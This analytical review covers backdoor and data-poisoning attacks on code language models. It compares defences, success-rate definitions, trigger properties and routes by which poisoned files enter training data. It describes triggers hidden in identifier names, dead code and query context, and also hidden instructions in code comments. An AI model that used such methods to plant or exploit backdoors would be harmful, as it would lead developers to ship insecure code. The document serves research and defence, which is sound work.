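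The attack success rates for defect detection are lower than one would expect even from a model without a backdoor. Lee and colleagues' clean CodeBERT classified at least half of the vulnerable functions as safe, and the models that EliBadCode repaired were no more accurate, at about 63%. The success rate of 2.64% may mean that the researchers counted only functions that the model had already recognized as vulnerable. Or the unlearning may have gone too far, so that the model now treats the trigger as a sign of a vulnerability. That would stop the attack but leave the model with an artificial association.

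In code search, the repair was only partial. The functions began in the middle of the list, and after the treatment the trigger still lifted them to about 25% of the way down. For the added token on CodeBERT, the ANR after treatment was 25.69%, compared with 21.57% for the same token in Sun and colleagues' original attack on that model, which faced no defence. The two experiments differ in their training and poisoning rate, but the repaired model clearly still responds to the trigger, since it ranks functions containing it almost as high as the earlier backdoored model did.

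The method reduced ordinary performance slightly, but by more than the abstract reports. According to the abstract, accuracy in defect detection fell by 0.01% on average. The results for the three models with the added token show a fall from 63.77% to 62.58%, or about 1.2 percentage points, so the abstract's figure may be a fraction mislabeled as a percentage. The search needs only 30 clean examples per class to reconstruct the trigger, but the fine-tuning used clean examples equal to 10% of the training set.

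Sun and colleagues left out dead code because they consider it easy for people and analysis tools to find. EliBadCode searches only for additions to names, so these results don't show how well it would remove a dead-code backdoor.

### Rewriting the code and checking the output

Standard programming tools can remove some triggers without detecting them first. Ye and colleagues note that a developer could erase name triggers by replacing every name in a training set using one fixed scheme, and could use static analysis to delete code that never runs. They also tested having a language model rewrite the code. This disrupted more than 97% of the triggers from earlier attacks but was less reliable against triggers that consist of equivalent rewrites of code.

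The most convenient defence against triggers in names is to replace all names, but CodeBERT did much worse at code search when Lu and colleagues tried this. A model trained on renamed code from the start might adapt to some extent, but it would still lose much of the information that connects a function with a query. Deleting dead code, the most convenient defence against dead-code triggers, loses far less because that code contributes nothing to the program.

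A defence can also act while the model writes code, as *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) does for models that generate Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. In tests on Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, the undefended attack succeeded in 45.5% of cases on average when 1% of the training data was poisoned, and more often at higher poisoning rates. With the defence, the success rate stayed below 5% even when 10% of the data was poisoned. The defended model solved 43.8% of the test problems at the first attempt, slightly more than the 41.7% an unpoisoned model solved. Writing hardware code from a description is closer to code completion than labelling or search is, but it doesn't involve the context triggers that distinguish completion attacks.

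None of these methods guarantees that a model will ignore every trigger-like pattern. *Securing Code Understanding* tested several defences against natural backdoors, which arise without any poisoning. The defences included activation clustering, KillBadCode, CodePurify, an unlearning method, and DeCE, which changes the training so that the model can't fit any one pattern too closely. Most did not help consistently across tasks and models. This is unsurprising for the filters, because a training set without poisoned examples contains nothing for them to remove.

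## What surveys and observations of real code corpora add

Surveys can show whether researchers define a measure the same way, and how many results rest on the same few models and datasets. They show much less about real training corpora, because most of the attacks they cover start with poisoned data already in the training set.

### Several meanings of success

In 2023, Hussain and colleagues complained that papers used even basic terms such as "backdoor" and "trigger" without precise definitions. Their main example is the attack success rate. Yang and colleagues count only outputs that match the attacker's target, whereas Harel-Canada and colleagues count every wrong answer. Suppose a model names 100 functions that contain a trigger. It names 40 correctly, gives 30 the attacker's target name and gives 30 some other wrong name. The success rate is 30% by the first definition and 60% by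 the second.

This example overstates the problem for code, because Harel-Canada and colleagues studied image classifiers and adversarial inputs. The two definitions also agree in defect detection, where a model that misclassifies a vulnerable function can only label it "safe".

In *Security of Language Models for Code*, a systematic review by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), the written definition of success rate differs from the formula. The written definition is the share of poisoned inputs that receive the target label. The formula keeps all of these inputs in the total but doesn't count a success if a clean model already gave the unaltered input that label. If the clean model labels 40 of 100 vulnerable functions safe, an attack that gets all 100 labelled safe scores 100% by the written definition and 60% by the formula. Li and colleagues also exclude those 40 functions from the total,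 so the same attack scores 100%.

Measures of detection can mislead too. Hussain and colleagues describe a "detection success rate" that Yang and colleagues used with spectral signatures. For N training examples, a poisoning rate α and a removal ratio β, the developer removes the αβN examples with the highest outlier scores. The measure is

DSR@β = (poisoned examples removed) / (αβN)

The formula gives the share of removed examples that are poisoned, although the name suggests the share of poisoned examples that the method finds. With 1,000 poisoned examples among 20,000 and β = 2, the developer removes 2,000 examples, so even a perfect detector scores only 50%. The developer also needs to know the poisoning rate in advance.

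Chen and colleagues repeat Yang and colleagues' finding that spectral signatures fail to detect about 85% of AFRAIDOOR's adaptive triggers, but they don't mention how many examples the method could remove. The 85% is hard to interpret without that number, because deleting 7.5% of the training set at random would miss 92.5% of the poisoned examples on average.

### Six properties of a trigger

*Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2024) compares the triggers in ten papers by six properties. The table applies this scheme to three attacks. For Schuster and colleagues' attack, it describes the version aimed at particular developers.

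| Property | Possible values | Schuster and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | AFRAIDOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage at which it enters | pretraining or fine-tuning | fine-tuning | fine-tuning | fine-tuning |
| Kinds of input it spans, such as text and code | one or several | several | several | one |
| Examples that receive it | chosen by some property, or random | chosen | chosen | random |
| Content | fixed, or varying between examples | fixed | fixed | varying |
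| Effect on the program's meaning | changes or preserves it | preserves | changes | preserves |
| Length | one token or several | several | several | several |

Wan and colleagues' attack and AFRAIDOOR differ in four of the six properties, as well as in their tasks, so a difference between their success rates can't be attributed to any one property. The scheme helps in planning experiments because it shows what a fair comparison would have to hold constant.

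Some of the classifications are doubtful. Hussain and colleagues say that dead code changes a program's meaning, but their 2023 survey describes randomly generated dead code as leaving the program's behaviour unchanged. For instance, the body of Wan and colleagues' loop never runs. It is probably more useful to distinguish adding statements from changing names. The first row is also too simple, since Schuster and colleagues trained their models from scratch for data poisoning, as did Wan and colleagues for two of their three models.

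A larger problem is that Hussain and colleagues treat BADCODE's trigger as a single word in the search query, with no link to the code. Chen and colleagues correctly describe it as an addition to a function or variable name. The word in the query is the target word, which Wan and colleagues' attack also needs. Hussain and colleagues nevertheless put the two attacks in different classes, so anyone using their comparison to study code search would see a difference that doesn't exist.

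The surveys also disagree about whether an attack by Cotroneo and colleagues has a trigger. The attack made models write insecure code in response to ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues report that up to 41% of the generated code was vulnerable at poisoning rates below 3%, and they say the attack needs no predefined trigger words. Hussain and colleagues count existing words in the request as the trigger. Their reading matches the idea of a context trigger, but if the words are common enough, a backdoored model becomes hard to distinguish from one that simply writes insecure code.

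### Predictions from how models read code

One study had found that CodeBERT gives more attention to names and function calls than to structural keywords such as `for` and `if`. From this, Hussain and colleagues inferred that triggers that insert code structures might influence such models less than triggers that change names.

Later results support this only in part. Name tokens generally worked better as triggers than dead code in Sun and colleagues' search experiments, and another study in the survey found that CodeBERT relies on individual tokens more than other models do in code search. But dead code never failed in Yang and colleagues' tests on CodeBERT. A model's attention to ordinary code is evidently a poor predictor of what it can learn from poisoned examples.

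They also suggested a *partial trigger*, in which some poisoned examples contain only part of the full pattern. They based this on a finding that code models lost little performance when researchers deleted random statements from the data. The 2023 survey lists no attack that had tried it. The KillBadCode results give some reason to doubt that it would work, since single tokens of a dead-code trigger had little effect, but larger fragments might do better.

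### How narrow the evidence is

Chen and colleagues searched six databases for their systematic review, covering work published from 2018 to August 2024. They narrowed 12,142 papers to 60 and found eight more through citations. Of the 68 papers, 40 concern adversarial attacks and only 16 backdoor attacks. Thirteen of the 16 use data poisoning and four use training-controlled attacks; the paper by Schuster and colleagues is in both groups.

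The following counts come from the review's tables.

| Feature | Backdoor attack papers (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Attacks code search | 3 |
| Attacks code completion | 2 |
| Attacks models that analyse compiled programs or detect malware | 4 |
| Tests CodeBERT | 6 |
| Uses Python functions from CodeSearchNet | 6 |
| Has a link to its code in the review | 14 |

All three search papers used both CodeBERT and the Python part of CodeSearchNet. Where they agree, the agreement could reflect that model or dataset.

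The wider literature is concentrated in the same way. Of all 68 papers, 24 used CodeBERT, which has about 125 million parameters, and only one used GPT-4. Eleven used CodeSearchNet's Python functions.

The links to released code are only a weak guarantee that the results can be checked. Chen and colleagues checked that the links worked but don't report rerunning any experiments. The link for Schuster and colleagues is probably a mistake, because it leads to the same address as the link for an unrelated paper on malware. *BadCS*, a preprint, is one of the two attacks without a link, which makes its disagreement with Wan and colleagues about small and pretrained models harder to resolve.

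They also argue that existing attacks often fail on large code models, and that backdoors become less effective as models grow. They cite no measurements for this, and later experiments give reason to doubt it. Ye and colleagues' attack on StarCoder and the attack on Qwen2.5-Coder in *Poison with Style* both reached success rates above 90%. Backdoors can therefore work well on models much larger than CodeBERT, though size may still make a difference, since neither experiment was a controlled comparison of model sizes.

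The newer *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds little to the counts. It lists eight poisoning attacks on models of source code, two of them on code search and one on completion. One of the eight hides instructions in comments in external code and appears to work through the model's prompt, not its training data. The other seven were tested on models from 2021 or earlier. Pan and colleagues name the lack of evaluation standards as a weakness of this research. For example, their table marks Schuster and colleagues' attack as having no target, while Hussain and colleagues call it targeted.

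### From public repositories to training data

The probability that a real attack works has two parts:

P(success) = P(enough poisoned examples enter and remain) × P(success, given those examples)

The experiments estimate only the probability that an attack works once poisoned files are in the training data. If that probability is 98%, the overall probability could still be close to zero or close to 98%, depending on how developers collect and clean their data. Chen and colleagues say only that developers might accidentally include files from a public platform.

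Poisoned files might not need to make up a large share of a corpus, since *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* reports high success rates at poisoning rates below 0.01%. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the number of poisoned files needed grows with the training set, so this finding can't be assumed to hold for corpora thousands of times larger.

Hussain and colleagues note in their survey that collection tools still fetch repositories whose licences restrict reuse, even when the owners post warnings. An owner's objection therefore doesn't reliably keep code out of training data. In response, a scheme called CoProtector has developers add poisoned examples to their own repositories so that they can later test whether a model was trained on them without permission. This means that a trigger found in a public repository doesn't prove that someone tried to spread insecure code. The survey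 doesn't report how many projects have adopted the scheme.

It is less clear what survives filtering. Chen and colleagues report that when Schuster and colleagues applied spectral signatures and activation clustering to completion models, the methods discarded most of the legitimate files and kept many of the poisoned ones. Those methods are designed to detect backdoors, whereas corpora are usually cleaned to remove duplicates, files with unsuitable licences and low-quality code. Such cleaning might remove poisoned files for unrelated reasons, or leave them all in place. Filtering by popularity is also less reliable if projects inflate their popularity figures, as some may. The attack experiments did not measure these effects, so they can't be used to estimate the first probability in the formula.

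Training data also comes from sources other than public repositories. Feedback Data Injection, another attack in the systematic review, exploits the feedback that users give to a code generation system. Its setting is closer to a deployed system than that of most of the experiments, but Chen and colleagues describe it as covering both backdoors and prompt injection, so readers need to separate the two sets of results before treating any as evidence about training data.

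A poisoned model does harm only if developers accept the code it suggests. Chen and colleagues summarise a study of programmers' habits, which found that poisoning had less influence through completion tools than through tools that generate whole pieces of code. Programmers using completion often took their first draft from the internet, while those using generators often kept the suggested code largely unchanged. Attack success rates for completion models may therefore overstate how much insecure code would end up in finished programs.

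### Evidence from deployed models

Every poisoning attack in these surveys' tables comes from a research paper, not from an investigation of a poisoned product. The absence of such investigations is only weak evidence that no poisoned product exists, because of how the surveys chose papers. Chen and colleagues accepted only papers that presented an attack or defence technique and excluded technical reports, so they would probably have rejected an incident report on both grounds. Hussain and colleagues chose papers partly for novelty and the standing of the journal or conference, which would also favour new techniques over incidents.

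Poisoning is hard to recognise, which limits what a lack of documented cases can show. A crude attack that gave bad suggestions to many users might well attract attention, but a successful backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, and its insecure suggestions look like mistakes that unpoisoned models also make. Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data either.

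Finding a trigger in a deployed model wouldn't prove that someone had poisoned it. PELICAN, a method for testing models that analyse compiled programs, found patterns that caused errors in all 15 of the unpoisoned models it was tested on. Chen and colleagues report that it succeeded 86.09% of the time with only three added instructions. Such weaknesses can come from ordinary flaws in the data or the training.

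Incidents involving prompts or retrieved documents need separate treatment because a coding assistant trained on clean data may still produce insecure code after processing a file with hidden instructions. Hussain and colleagues exclude attacks through prompts from their classification because they leave the model's weights unchanged. Investigators can remove the outside text and repeat the request. If the insecure output disappears, the text probably caused it, though it might also have contained the trigger for a backdoor. To show that training data were responsible, investigators would need to find the poisoned examples and, ideally, train a comparable model without them.
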